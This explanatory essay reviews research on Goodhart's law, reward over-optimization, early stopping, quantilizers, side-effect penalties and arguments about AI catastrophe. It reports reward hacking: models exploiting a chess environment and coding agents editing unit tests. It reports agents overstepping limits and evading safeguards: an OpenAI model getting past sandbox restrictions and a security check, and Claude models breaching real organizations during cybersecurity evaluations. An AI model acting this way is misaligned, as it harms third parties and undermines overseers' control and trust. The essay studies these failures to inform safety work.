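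A more powerful agent also doesn't always require more information from its designers. If an agent could bring about any outcome with certainty, attainability would be 1, and designers would need to identify only one safe outcome. The bound is large when the agent can reach many outcomes but designers can't tell in advance which ones. An agent could be powerful enough to ruin the world and still be unable to bring about any particular good outcome its designers described.

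### A target that is almost right

In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) assume that training can limit how often an agent's values differ from human values across all possible states of the world, which is a much stronger guarantee than real developers have. They ask whether an agent that meets this limit could still be catastrophic. An agent is catastrophic in their sense if, as optimization power grows without limit, the expected value for people falls to that of the worst possible state, whatever the optimization method and starting point.

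One example of the danger is an agent that controls two railway switches as two trains approach a junction. Unnecessary turns delay the trains, and if both trains turn, they collide.

| What the trains do | Value to people | Value to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Both go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and collide | 0 | 1 |

The agent agrees with people about three of the four states, but it will choose the collision. Cross and colleagues prove that when people regard no state as perfect and don't value all states equally, a test that permits even one wrong state will pass some catastrophic agent. A junction with 20 switches has about a million settings, and a test that rules out every catastrophic agent can't permit an error on any of them.

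The requirement is less strict if people regard many states as perfect. A catastrophic agent then has to misjudge all of those states and also overvalue the worst state. If 100,000 of the million settings were perfect, a test that allowed errors in 9% of settings would still exclude every fully catastrophic agent.

When the world can vary continuously, no test of this kind is strict enough. Cross and colleagues start with human values and add a very thin spike at the worst state, so that the agent prefers that state to all others. The spike can be made thin enough to pass the test however small an error rate the designers permit. They describe this construction as not particularly natural and stress that they have shown only that catastrophic proxies exist. Their result doesn't establish how often training would produce one.

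The railway example shows that a mistake leading to catastrophe can be possible but unlikely. Suppose the agent misjudges exactly one of the four states, each state is equally likely to be the misjudged one, and the mistaken value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The agent will choose the collision only if it gives that state a value above 0.9, which happens 2.5% of the time. It will send both trains straight 75% of the time and cause only a delay in the remaining cases.

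Because of Goodhart's curse, random errors become much more dangerous as the number of states grows. If the agent assigned random values to a random 1% of the million settings, or about 10,000, it would almost certainly rate at least one of them above 0.9. If people valued no setting above 0.9, the agent would then choose one of these misjudged settings, which would be no better than one picked at random.

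But we have no reason to expect training to distribute errors at random. An agent that has learned that collisions are bad at most junctions has probably learned that they are bad at the others too. Cross and colleagues note that machine learning tends to favour simple functions, and they expect the most natural proxies that pass a strict test to agree well with human values. To estimate the probability of catastrophe from this, they would need to know which functions are simple for a real training process, and nobody has worked that out.

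Cross and colleagues also show that a target can be dangerous even if it leaves nothing out. A restaurant agent might care about both the number of meals it serves and customer satisfaction, but weigh them differently from its owner. It could then serve as many meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction completely. They prove that such a target can do serious harm exactly when some efficient state, meaning one where nothing can improve without making something else worse, is very bad for people.

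In Neth's example, a moderate error in the weights does little harm. If the proxy counts happiness twice as heavily as beauty, maximizing it gives a true utility of 6.47, compared with the best possible 6.64. An extreme error is as bad as leaving beauty out, but beauty falls to zero only if happiness counts at least 19 times as heavily. These figures would differ with other limits on resources.

### Which goals, and how much optimization

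None of these models clearly represents human extinction. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) address it directly in *Extinction Risks from AI*, through a hypothesis they call Extinction-level Goodhart's Law. Its weak version is that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, would lead to human extinction. They take no position on whether this is true, and ask what kind of model could help settle it.

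They set out a typical argument for the hypothesis in four steps. First, people can't specify their values perfectly. Second, a system with a misspecified goal has a reason to disrupt its surroundings, because it can use almost anything as a resource. Third, enough disruption kills people, because they depend on those surroundings, and the system may also have a reason to kill them sooner if they object. Fourth, restrictions on the system's actions will fail if it is powerful enough, because it can persuade people to act for it, copy itself elsewhere, break the restrictions or do something nobody foresaw.

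Only the first step of the argument is about the target alone. The second involves acquiring resources and the last involves escaping human control, so power-seeking is part of the argument even though the hypothesis mentions only goals and optimization. Someone could accept that every target is flawed and still reject the conclusion by arguing that restrictions can hold.

Kovarik and colleagues argue that a model is informative about the argument only if it represents each of these steps. For example, the model can't include the things people care about as ready-made quantities, and the system must be able to take apart almost anything around it. By this standard, the model of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell is too simple to settle the question, because it treats well-being as a number that a designer could in principle include in the target, and its off switch always works. A model that met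 all the conditions might be too complicated for anyone to solve, while a realistic experiment could require building the dangerous system. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that current scientific methods might be unable to detect the risk, if it exists, which would leave no proof for either confident alarm or confident reassurance.

Even if someone proved the weak version, its practical meaning would depend on the order of two phrases. Compare these claims:

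- For every flawed goal, there is an amount of optimization that causes extinction.
- There is an amount of optimization at which every flawed goal causes extinction.

The first claim is the weak version. Imagine an endless list of flawed goals in which the first goal becomes lethal at 10 units of optimization, the second at 20, the third at 30 and so on. The first claim is true of this list, but the second is false because goals further down the list are still safe whatever amount a system applies. If the list were finite, both claims would be true, since the largest number on it would be enough to make every goal lethal. But that number might be far more than any real system could reach, so someone who thinks AI poses no danger could accept the weak version without contradiction.

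For a particular goal, developers would need to know when further optimization starts to do harm, when the result becomes worse than doing nothing, and when it becomes lethal. In Neth's example, starting from (3, 3), the first point comes when happiness reaches 3.58 and the second when it reaches 4, and the example has no lethal point. If a real system reached the first two points long before the third, people would have time to notice the damage and stop the system, but they would get no warning if it passed all three in a single action.

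## How much optimization pressure is too much

How hard a proxy can safely be optimized depends mainly on how often it makes very large errors and whether those errors favour bad options. Two proxies can match the true objective equally well on average, yet under heavy optimization one keeps improving results while the other soon stops improving them or reverses the earlier gains.

### When more pressure keeps helping

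In the bell-curve example, the best of 1,000 drafts had an average proxy score of about 4.6 and an average true quality of about 2.3. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for independent bell-curve errors. With both averages set to zero, it is:

expected true value = proxy score × variance of true value / (variance of true value + variance of error)

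In the example, half of the winner's score came from quality because quality and error both had a variance of 1. A much noisier proxy would still help. If the errors had a standard deviation of 3, only a tenth of the winner's score would come from quality, but the highest-scoring of 1,000 drafts would be about 1.0 better than a typical one.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) shows that pressure also keeps helping when errors are related to the true value, if the two follow a joint bell curve and the true value varies more than the error. The paper calls this benign Goodhart. The score becomes almost useless for telling the very best drafts apart, but the selected drafts as a group keep improving as the cut-off rises. If all proxies behaved like this, strong optimization of a flawed target would be less useful than it looked but would never cause a catastrophe.

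### When errors have heavier tails than value

Errors have heavy tails when extreme errors, though rare, are much more common than under a bell curve. Height has light tails, so if two people have a combined height of 4.2 metres, both are probably tall. Wealth has heavy tails, so if two people have a combined fortune of $1 billion, one of them probably owns nearly all of it. Similarly, a very high proxy score usually reflects both quality and luck when errors have light tails, but one enormous error when they have heavy tails.

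El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove several results of this kind. To illustrate one of them, suppose the true quality of a chatbot's drafts is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The reward model adds an error that follows a power law. The error is at least 0.05, and the chance that it exceeds x is (0.05/x)³. The reward model's score has a correlation of about 0.99 with true quality, which looks excellent.

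| Drafts kept | Lowest proxy score kept | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Top 52% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Top 4.5% | 1.03 | 0.96 |
| Top 1 in 660 | 1.2 | 0.86 |
| Top 1 in 21,000 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Top 1 in 710,000 | 5 | 0.56 |

At first, a higher cut-off removes poor drafts. But no draft's quality can exceed 1, so a score well above 1 requires a large error. At a cut-off of 1.2, a perfect draft is 216 times as likely to pass as a worthless one, because it needs a much smaller error. At a cut-off of 5, it is only about twice as likely. With enough pressure, selection becomes no better than picking a draft at random.

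If quality and error both followed bell curves with the same correlation, El-Mhamdi and Hoang's estimate implies that the score would remain a useful guide to the surviving drafts until only about one in 4.5 billion survived. For heavy-tailed errors, they suggest a rough rule that developers keep at least a fraction √(1/ρ² − 1) of the candidates, where ρ is the correlation. With a correlation of 0.99, developers would keep at least the top 14%. Keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. In the example, quality peaks when about 4% of drafts survive, so the rule would stop selection a little early.

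The two papers label these outcomes differently. In the 2024 paper, "strong" Goodhart means that more pressure on the proxy reduces the true value. Majka and El-Mhamdi use the word only for cases where the true value falls to its minimum, so by their definition the example is only weak Goodhart.

| True value | Error | True value as pressure rises | 2024 label | 2025 label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
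| Bell curve | Independent, bell curve | Keeps rising | Very weak | Benign |
| Spread evenly between limits | Independent, exponential | Rises, then levels off | Weak | Weak |
| Spread evenly between limits | Independent, power law | Rises, then falls to the level of a random choice | Strong | Weak |
| Exponential | Power law, with large errors mostly on bad options | Falls to its minimum | – | Strong |

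Problems can also appear only under very strong selection. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's cases, the true value and the error both follow power laws, but the error has the heavier tail. The score becomes misleading only when selection keeps about one candidate in four million, so tests at ordinary pressure would have shown steady improvement. For the log-normal, another heavy-tailed distribution, their calculations suggest that the true value could rise, fall and then rise again as selection tightens. They haven't proved this, and it may not hold for smaller errors.

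### When the largest errors favour bad options

If a proxy's errors are heavy-tailed and independent of the true value, even extreme optimization leaves people about as well off as choosing a candidate at random would. This is a disaster only if a typical candidate is disastrous. People end up worse off than that only if the largest errors favour bad options, as they do when a system can raise its score by sacrificing a feature the proxy omits.

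El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the true value eventually falls without limit as optimization pressure rises. At every level of true value, the proxy's errors average zero and have the same variance, so a developer who checked the proxy for bias and typical accuracy would find nothing wrong. But the errors have heavier tails for worse options, so stronger selection increasingly favours the worst options.

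Majka and El-Mhamdi study a milder case, where large errors tend to accompany low true value. Doubling a high cut-off divides the expected true value by about four if the chance of an error above x falls in proportion to 1/x², and by about eight if it falls in proportion to 1/x³. Expected true value falls faster with the lighter tail in this case, so developers can't judge a proxy by its tails alone.

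These cases are mathematical constructions, and real errors may not behave this way. El-Mhamdi and Hoang argue that feedback between an algorithm and its users could produce similar errors. They simulated a recommender whose users come to like what they have already seen, and a proxy that underestimates this effect. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the proxy had a correlation of 0.8 with users' real satisfaction. Real satisfaction was about 56,500 for the best version, but only 986 for the version with the highest proxy score. El-Mhamdi and Hoang acknowledge that the simulation isn't compelling evidence. Its formula for satisfaction adds up to 100,000 points for a near-exact match between content and taste, which partly accounts for the very large differences between versions.

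### The over-optimization curves of 2022

Gao and colleagues measured over-optimization in language models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family, which is now several generations old. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of these labels to train smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized answers against the smaller models and scored the results with the gold model.

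They fitted a curve for each method of optimization, where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model:

- best of n: gold score = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the method and the reward model. Both curves rise and then fall. By these formulas, best-of-n sampling loses its entire gain at four times the KL divergence of its peak, and reinforcement learning at about 7.4 times. If best-of-n sampling peaked at 4 nats, or about 150 drafts, its gain would disappear at 16 nats, or about 24 million drafts. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula from data on up to 1,000 drafts, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

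Larger reward models and more training data improved the gold scores. Making the chatbot larger had less effect on over-optimization. Chatbots with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold scores at almost the same KL divergence, and the gaps between their proxy and gold scores were also similar. This is some evidence against the idea that more capable systems find more of a proxy's errors, though a fivefold difference in size is small by current standards.

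Independent bell-curve errors would have kept the gold score rising, so they can't explain these results. But the gold model was a GPT-3 model, so the experiment couldn't reveal errors that the gold model and the proxies shared. The labels also lacked the inconsistency of human judgements, because the gold model always labelled the higher-scoring answer as better.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends the reinforcement-learning curve to methods that learn from preferences without training a separate reward model. GPT-4's judgements replaced the gold score, and the curve fitted them with half the error of a simple quadratic. Correcting for answer length didn't prevent over-optimization and may have made it worse.

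The models in these experiments only wrote answers and had no means of gaining control over anything, so power-seeking can't explain why their answers got worse as optimization pressure increased. This is good evidence that a flawed proxy can do damage by itself. But the only damage was a lower score from another language model, which is very far from a catastrophe.

### A penalty that heavy tails defeat

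Developers who train a chatbot on human feedback usually reduce its reward in proportion to its KL divergence from the base model it started from. They hope that staying close to familiar behaviour will keep the chatbot where the reward model is accurate. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this penalty can fail if the reward has a heavy tail.

Suppose the chance that one of the base model's answers scores above x is 1/x³. One answer in a billion billion then scores above a million. A trained model could behave like the base model, except that one in every 10,000 of its answers is drawn from those scoring above a million. Its average score would rise by about 150. The optimization pressure, measured as KL divergence from the base model, would be only 0.003 nats, about a sixtieth of the pressure from picking the better of two answers. If scores followed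 a bell curve with standard deviation 1, the same divergence could not raise the average by more than 0.1.

The penalty has little effect here because it is an average over all answers, and nearly all of them are unchanged. If the rare high scores come from errors in the reward, the average true quality stays about the same as in the base model. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, although by "catastrophic" they mean only that optimization achieved nothing. The result would be a catastrophe in the ordinary sense if the rare answer did enormous harm. An agent that takes thousands of actions a day would soon take one that it chooses only once in 10,000 times.

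The theorem shows that such models exist, but training might not find them. Kwa and colleagues think the score and the divergence would more likely grow together, which might allow true quality to grow as well. They are more pessimistic about what happens when developers hold the divergence fixed. A model that already gets most of its score from rare exploits can then raise its score by making the exploits more extreme, and keep the divergence at the same level by letting its ordinary answers get worse.

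Developers can prevent the problem by setting upper and lower limits on the reward, but this can make the proxy less accurate in other ways. For example, a stock-trading agent with such limits would have no reason to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one.

### Whether real reward models have heavy tails

Kwa and colleagues tested two openly available reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. The smaller model's scores for 30,000 random strings of text roughly followed a bell curve. So did Starling's scores for 16,000 answers from a Llama chatbot. Starling's scores for random strings were ambiguous, because one outlier could indicate a heavy tail.

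An automated search for strings with extreme scores also found nothing useful to an optimizer. If the chatbot gave the best of these strings in 1% of its answers, its KL divergence would rise to about 13 nats, but its average score would increase by only about 0.02. Selecting good answers in the usual way would raise the average score far more at the same divergence.

These results are reassuring about two small models, but the search covered a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings. Light-tailed scores also suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed. Future rewards may have heavier tails, particularly if developers train agents on quantities such as profit, because financial returns are heavy-tailed.

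The results are also hard to reconcile with the 2022 curves, in which the gold score fell, because independent, light-tailed errors should not make it fall. Kwa and colleagues think the errors probably depend on quality, so that whatever earns an answer an undeserved high score also tends to make it worse. Alternatively, the errors in OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than those in the open models.

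Even light-tailed errors can stop optimization from helping if they depend on quality. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, a proxy scores exceptional drafts exactly but ordinary drafts noisily. Although the errors average zero at every level of quality, the highest scores go mostly to ordinary drafts with large positive errors, so more optimization pressure doesn't select the exceptional ones.

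### Exploited tests in newer models

Newer language models also exploit flaws in the tests that measure them. Maier and colleagues cite experiments from 2025 in which researchers instructed models to win against a chess program. Models such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 often exploited flaws in the chess environment to register a win, once they had inferred that the program was too strong to beat legally. The example with evenly spread quality suggests why, since no draft in it could be better than 1 and only an error could raise the score further. Similarly, if a model's best play isn't enough to beat the program, it can win only by exploiting a flaw.

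Coding agents can do this too. Marklund and colleagues point to reports of agents that modified unit tests, the small automatic checks programmers write for their code, to improve their benchmark results. They cite *ImpossibleBench* (2026), in which Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini measure how readily language models exploit test cases. A high rate of cheating would show that the tests have flaws and that models exploit them. To find out whether more pressure makes the cheating worse, researchers would have to compare similar models trained for different lengths of time on the same flawed tests.

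### Stopping early

If too much pressure causes the harm, limiting the pressure should prevent it. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues tested this in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), using small simulated worlds such as grids that an agent moves across. They generated many pairs of true and proxy rewards, from very similar to almost unrelated, and gradually increased the pressure on the proxy. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell.

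Geometry helps explain why optimizing a proxy can help at first and then hurt. Suppose a walker wants to go north but has a faulty compass that points north-east. In an open field, following the compass also takes the walker north. Then they reach a long wall that runs slightly south of east. Following the wall still takes them further in the compass's direction, so they continue, but they are now moving slightly south. In the mathematics, the angle between north and the compass's direction represents the proxy's error, and the walls represent the limits on what an agent can do in its world.

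If the walker knows the compass's largest possible error, θ, they can avoid losing ground without knowing the true direction. They need to stop when each metre they walk takes them less than sin θ metres in the compass's direction. If the compass could be wrong by up to 45°, the threshold is 0.71. Walking along a wall that runs 10° south of east takes the walker only 0.57 metres in the compass's direction per metre, so they stop at the wall.

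This rule prevented the fall in true reward in every experiment, but it also reduced the reward by between 10% and 44% on average, depending on the type and size of the world. The rule is pessimistic because it stops as soon as further optimization could harm at least one possible true objective within the permitted error. If the walker's true direction had been east, for example, continuing along the wall would have been better.

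The rule fails when developers underestimate the error. A walker who wrongly believed the compass was off by at most 30° would use a threshold of 0.5 and keep walking along the wall. Karwowski and colleagues warn that, in the worst case, the result can be as bad as with no early stopping.

Maier and colleagues worry that nobody can find the point of failure in advance. Early stopping partly addresses this, because developers need only an upper limit on the proxy's error. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the error from expert judgements of the true reward. That may work for a narrow task, but experts would find it much harder to judge a general-purpose system that acts in situations nobody has seen. The agents in these experiments also had no way to stop the researchers from ending their training.

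### Quantilizers

Developers can also limit how selectively a system chooses among its options. In 2016, the AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed one such system, the quantilizer. It starts with a base policy that people regard as reasonably safe, such as imitating human experts. It ranks the actions this policy might take by their proxy scores, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one at random, weighted by how likely the base policy was to take it.

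A quantilizer with q = 0.1 can make no action more than ten times as likely as it was under the base policy. Expected harm is therefore at most ten times the base policy's, however badly the proxy misjudges harmful actions. This bound doesn't depend on the tails of the errors, so it holds in the case where the KL penalty failed. In that case, a trained model could give an answer once in 10,000 times when the base model gave it once in a billion billion. The quantilizer could give that answer at most once in 100 million billion times.

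The quantilizer gives up performance in return for its bound on expected harm. In the bell-curve example, a random draft from the top tenth has an average true quality of about 1.2, compared with 2.3 for the best of 1,000. Much better results require a much smaller q. To find a cancer treatment that the base policy would propose only once in a million attempts, developers would have to set q at about one in a million. The bound would then permit up to a million times the base policy's expected harm.

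The guarantee also depends on how safe the base policy is. If experts occasionally do something disastrous, a quantilizer that imitates them with q = 0.1 could do it ten times as often. The bound grows quickly when the system makes a series of choices. If a disaster requires ten particular actions in a row, and the system quantilizes each action separately with the same q, the disaster could become ten billion times as likely as under the base policy. If the system instead chose a whole plan at once, the factor would stay at ten, but its developers would need a safe base policy for whole plans.

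A safe quantilizer wouldn't show whether flawed targets or power-seeking is the main danger. If the base policy almost never tries to gain control, the quantilizer will rarely try either, so both accounts predict that it will be safer than a system that maximizes its score.

### Goldilocks' Law

Marklund and colleagues' third theorem, Goldilocks' Law, is more encouraging than their two theorems on how much information a safe target needs. It shows that a proxy with very little information about people's values can still be useful if designers limit the optimization pressure.

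The agent starts by choosing at random among the policies that would look best to someone who knew nothing about the environment or what people value. It then shifts towards policies with higher proxy scores, subject to a KL penalty for moving away from the initial mixture. A parameter λ sets the optimization pressure. According to the theorem, for any positive limit on the information in the proxy, however small, there is some proxy within that limit and some positive λ for which the agent does better than the best uninformed policy.

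For example, an electricity company might have two maintenance plans that look equally good, but one would prevent more blackouts. Even a weak hint about which plan is better can improve the expected result. The theorem requires some chance that the initial policies differ in how well they turn out, because otherwise choosing among them would gain nothing.

The theorem shows only that a suitable proxy exists. Designers might pick a different proxy that makes things worse, and the guaranteed improvement could be tiny. Marklund and colleagues also acknowledge that limiting an agent's capabilities limits the value it can produce, including the discoveries that make very capable systems attractive.

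The theorem also doesn't specify which λ designers should use. If they raise it gradually and watch the results, they might get no warning. In the case where trouble began at one candidate in four million, they would have seen only improvement until then.

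## Reckless side effects

Limiting how hard a system optimizes makes it less thorough at everything, including the useful part of its job. Designers could instead let it optimize hard but penalize it for damage along the way. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) lists avoiding side effects among five problems that researchers could start testing immediately. Misdirected optimization looks most convincing as an explanation of catastrophe here, because a system can destroy something without seeking control over anyone.

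### The vase and the box

Suppose a robot earns reward for moving a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path. Going around the vase takes longer, so the robot will probably knock it over. Designers who thought of the vase could penalize breaking it, but the robot could also short an electrical socket or damage the walls, and nobody can list every possible kind of damage. Amodei and colleagues attribute such damage to indifference toward whatever the objective leaves out, as with the irrigation system that drained the town's river.

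One remedy is to penalize the agent for changing its environment, but "change" is hard to define. If the penalty covers every difference from the starting state, the agent can reduce it by preventing changes it didn't cause, including those that people make. Designers could instead compare the result with what would have happened if the agent had stood still. But standing still may be a poor baseline, because a robot carrying a heavy box can't always stop safely.

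Amodei and colleagues also suggest penalizing influence. They would prefer a cleaning robot not to bring a bucket of water into a room full of electronics, even if it never means to use the water there, because the bucket puts it in a position to do a lot of damage. One existing measure of influence, called empowerment, is roughly how much information an agent's possible actions carry about its future state. This measure can be badly wrong about the size of an impact. A button that cuts the power to a million homes counts as only one bit, because the agent can either press it or not. An agent penalized for empowerment might also smash a vase to remove the option of smashing it later.

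### A penalty on changed abilities

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, measure side effects by what the agent could still achieve afterwards. The designers supply some auxiliary goals, which the agent isn't meant to pursue. For each action, the agent estimates how well it could achieve each of these goals after acting and after doing nothing. The penalty adds up the differences, whether they are gains or losses:

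adjusted reward = task reward − λ × (total change in attainable scores) / (total attainable score after doing nothing)

The designers choose λ, which sets how cautious the agent is.

In one of the test worlds, a crate stands between the agent and its goal. The agent can push the crate but can't pull it, so a crate in the corner stays there. Suppose there are three auxiliary goals and λ is 0.6:

| | Do nothing | Push the crate into the corner | Take a longer route and leave the crate movable |
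|---|---|---|---|
| Attainable score for putting the crate by the door | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Attainable score for putting the crate by the window | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Attainable score for standing at the charger | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Total change | 0 | 20 | 2 |
| Task reward | 0 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Adjusted reward | 0 | 0.60 | 0.91 |

The penalty makes the agent take the longer route instead of jamming the crate in the corner to save a little time, although nobody told it that jammed crates are bad. In the experiments, five random auxiliary goals were enough to produce this behavior. Turner and colleagues think the method works because an agent's abilities to achieve different goals tend to rise and fall together. A jammed crate gets in the way of many goals, probably including the one the designers would have chosen if they had thought of everything. If the crate can still be moved, the designers can correct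 the agent's goal later and the agent will still be able to achieve it.

The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses because a penalty on losses alone would permit the agent to disable its off switch. Shutdown would leave the agent unable to achieve any goal. If it will be shut down unless it disables the switch, then disabling the switch preserves abilities it would otherwise lose.

Turner's theorem measures power by averaging over possible goals, so a penalty based on random goals is roughly a penalty on gaining or losing power. Turner later included this method in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022). If the penalty prevents damage, we therefore can't tell from its success which account is right.

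The simplest version failed the off-switch test. It compares acting now with waiting one step and then doing whatever is best for the auxiliary goal. If the agent has two steps before shutdown, it can wait for one and disable the switch in the next, so disabling it now seems to change almost nothing. With the discount rate from the experiments and an auxiliary goal of staying on, the two scores are 250 and 249, so the penalty is only 1. Comparing with actual shutdown would make it 250. Turner and colleagues solve this by simulating several steps of inaction, so that the comparison includes the shutdown.

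These worlds were small grids with episodes of at most 20 steps. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the idea to language-model agents by replacing the auxiliary goals with scores from several weaker overseers. The original penalty also tracks the agent's abilities, which may differ from people's. For example, if a robot changed the lock on a workshop and kept the only key, the staff would lose far more than the robot.

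### Damage with and without knowledge

The robot might also break the vase because its camera missed it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, separates these cases by what the system knew. Harm that the developers didn't intend is misalignment if the AI system caused it knowingly, and a mistake otherwise. "Knowing" here includes anything that could in principle be predicted from the system or its training, even if the system couldn't put it into words. In the paper's example of a mistake, an AI system jokes about death without knowing that the user is at a funeral.

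A robot that sees the vase and breaks it to save time is misaligned in this sense, although it isn't malicious. In the case of the failed monsoon, the cooling system was misaligned if its own forecasts showed that the rains would fail, but it made a mistake if nobody could have predicted this from the system or its training.

Mistakes come from missing information or ability, so Shah and colleagues expect more capable systems to make fewer of them. But greater ability wouldn't stop a system from causing damage it is indifferent to. A more capable robot would notice more vases, but it would also find more shortcuts that involve breaking them.

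### A result posted to GitHub

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work on its own for very long periods. In an internal test, OpenAI gave the model a public challenge to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it found a significant improvement. Its instructions were to post results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. But the challenge's rules ask entrants to submit results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, and the model tried to follow those rules. Restrictions on its test environment blocked the upload, so the model spent an hour finding a way past them and posted the result on GitHub.

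OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other entrants had already seen the method, and six later records cite it. The harm was unusual because the other entrants presumably liked this side effect, and Amodei and colleagues point out that there is no need to avoid a side effect that everyone likes. But OpenAI lost some control over its own results and some confidence in its restrictions.

Misunderstanding explains part of what happened, because the model had two conflicting sets of instructions. Error may also have contributed, since OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and that training them to remember kept them aligned for longer. But neither explains why the model spent an hour getting past the restrictions. The restrictions were evidence that somebody didn't want the upload to happen, and earlier models gave up at that point. Pressure to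 finish the task best explains why the new model kept going.

This failure differs somewhat from the one in the vase example. The designers had stated the restriction, but it carried too little weight against finishing the job, so a longer list of things to protect wouldn't necessarily have helped.

Ignorance explains another incident even less well. The same model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a security check stopped it, the model worked around the check, and wrote in both its reasoning and its comments to the user that it intended to do so. By DeepMind's definition, this is misalignment if it caused harm.

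OpenAI paused access to the model, added safeguards and replayed some of the tasks. The new monitoring still missed some incidents, all of which OpenAI judged minor. In one, which closely resembles the vase example, some of the model's searches had frozen, and it tried to end every process it had permission to end. The command timed out before it ran.

### Three breached organizations

Ten days after OpenAI's post, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organizations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, which the company began after learning that OpenAI models had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The break-ins happened in six of those runs.

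In each run, the target was a "flag", a piece of secret information on another machine in a fictional scenario. The prompt told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the model did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that provided the tests. The prompt set no limits on where to look for the flag.

| Model | Harm to real organizations | Response to signs that the targets were real |
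|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Took credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of a company's data | Recognized in all four runs that the system was real, but didn't stop |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that ran on 15 systems, then used credentials stolen from a security company to go further into its systems | Considered that the internet might be real, then decided it was still in a simulation |
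| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

Fortune (2026) reported that the models "broke out" of their test environment, but Anthropic says the connection was open and no model deliberately tried to escape. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and says it found no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. The company was assessing its own models, and was still discussing an outside review at the time.

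Misunderstanding explains most of what happened. Like the system that joked at the funeral, the models didn't know a crucial fact about their surroundings, and in this case people had told them the opposite. The prompt also didn't say which systems were off limits, which would have been easy to fix. Anthropic thinks the models would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had made this clear.

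Misunderstanding is a weaker explanation of what Opus 4.7 did once it knew the company was real. Anthropic says the model continued its attack because it assumed the company was part of the exercise, but reports such reasoning in only two of the four runs. Pressure to capture the flag explains at least as well why the model continued.

Mythos 5 is the hardest case. Early on, it reasoned that publishing the software on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then concluded that the internet was fake, partly because the date was 2026 and partly because it didn't recognize the genuine authorities that certified its connections. This may have been a simple mistake, but it was also the only conclusion that allowed the model to continue.

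Shah and colleagues describe how training could produce convenient beliefs. If developers reward a trading system for profits and penalize insider trading only when they catch it, the system may come to "honestly believe" that its trades are legitimate. They count this as misalignment because the training caused the belief. Nobody has shown that anything similar happened to Mythos 5. Researchers could test this by giving it the same clues in a task where believing it was in a simulation had no advantage. If it still concluded that the internet was fake, error would be the better explanation.

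Mythos 5 also tried to get money for a phone number, which it needed to open an account. It needed the money for only one step of one task, and Anthropic reports that the models worked only on finding the flag. People who blame power-seeking could still see the attempt as an early sign of it, because getting money is a standard example of instrumental convergence. But a capable system would be expected to look for resources its task requires under either explanation, so the attempt isn't evidence for power-seeking over misdirected optimization, or the reverse.

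### How far the damage can reach

None of these incidents came close to catastrophe. People who see power-seeking as central to AI risk reply that side effects become catastrophic only when a system already controls a great deal, and that the robot with the box can break only what is in the room.

*The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture* (Turner, writing as TurnTrout, 2020) proposes that flawed goals tend to lead to catastrophe because an agent can pursue them better by gaining power. Turner accepts that human values are fragile in Yudkowsky's sense, but argues that people's ability to get what they want is much sturdier. People who still have energy, resources and time can build a better future after a loss. To cause a catastrophe, an AI system would therefore have to take control of the future away from them, which it would normally have reason to do only if this served its own goal. Turner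 allows for exceptions, such as an AI that mismanages a power grid and triggers a nuclear war.

Shah and colleagues likewise doubt that a mistake alone would cause severe harm, because defences against deliberate attacks should also stop accidents and few settings allow a handful of careless actions to do enormous damage. They see two main exceptions. Military competition might push governments to deploy AI despite the risks, and an AI scientist might unknowingly develop something dangerous, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of life's usual molecules).

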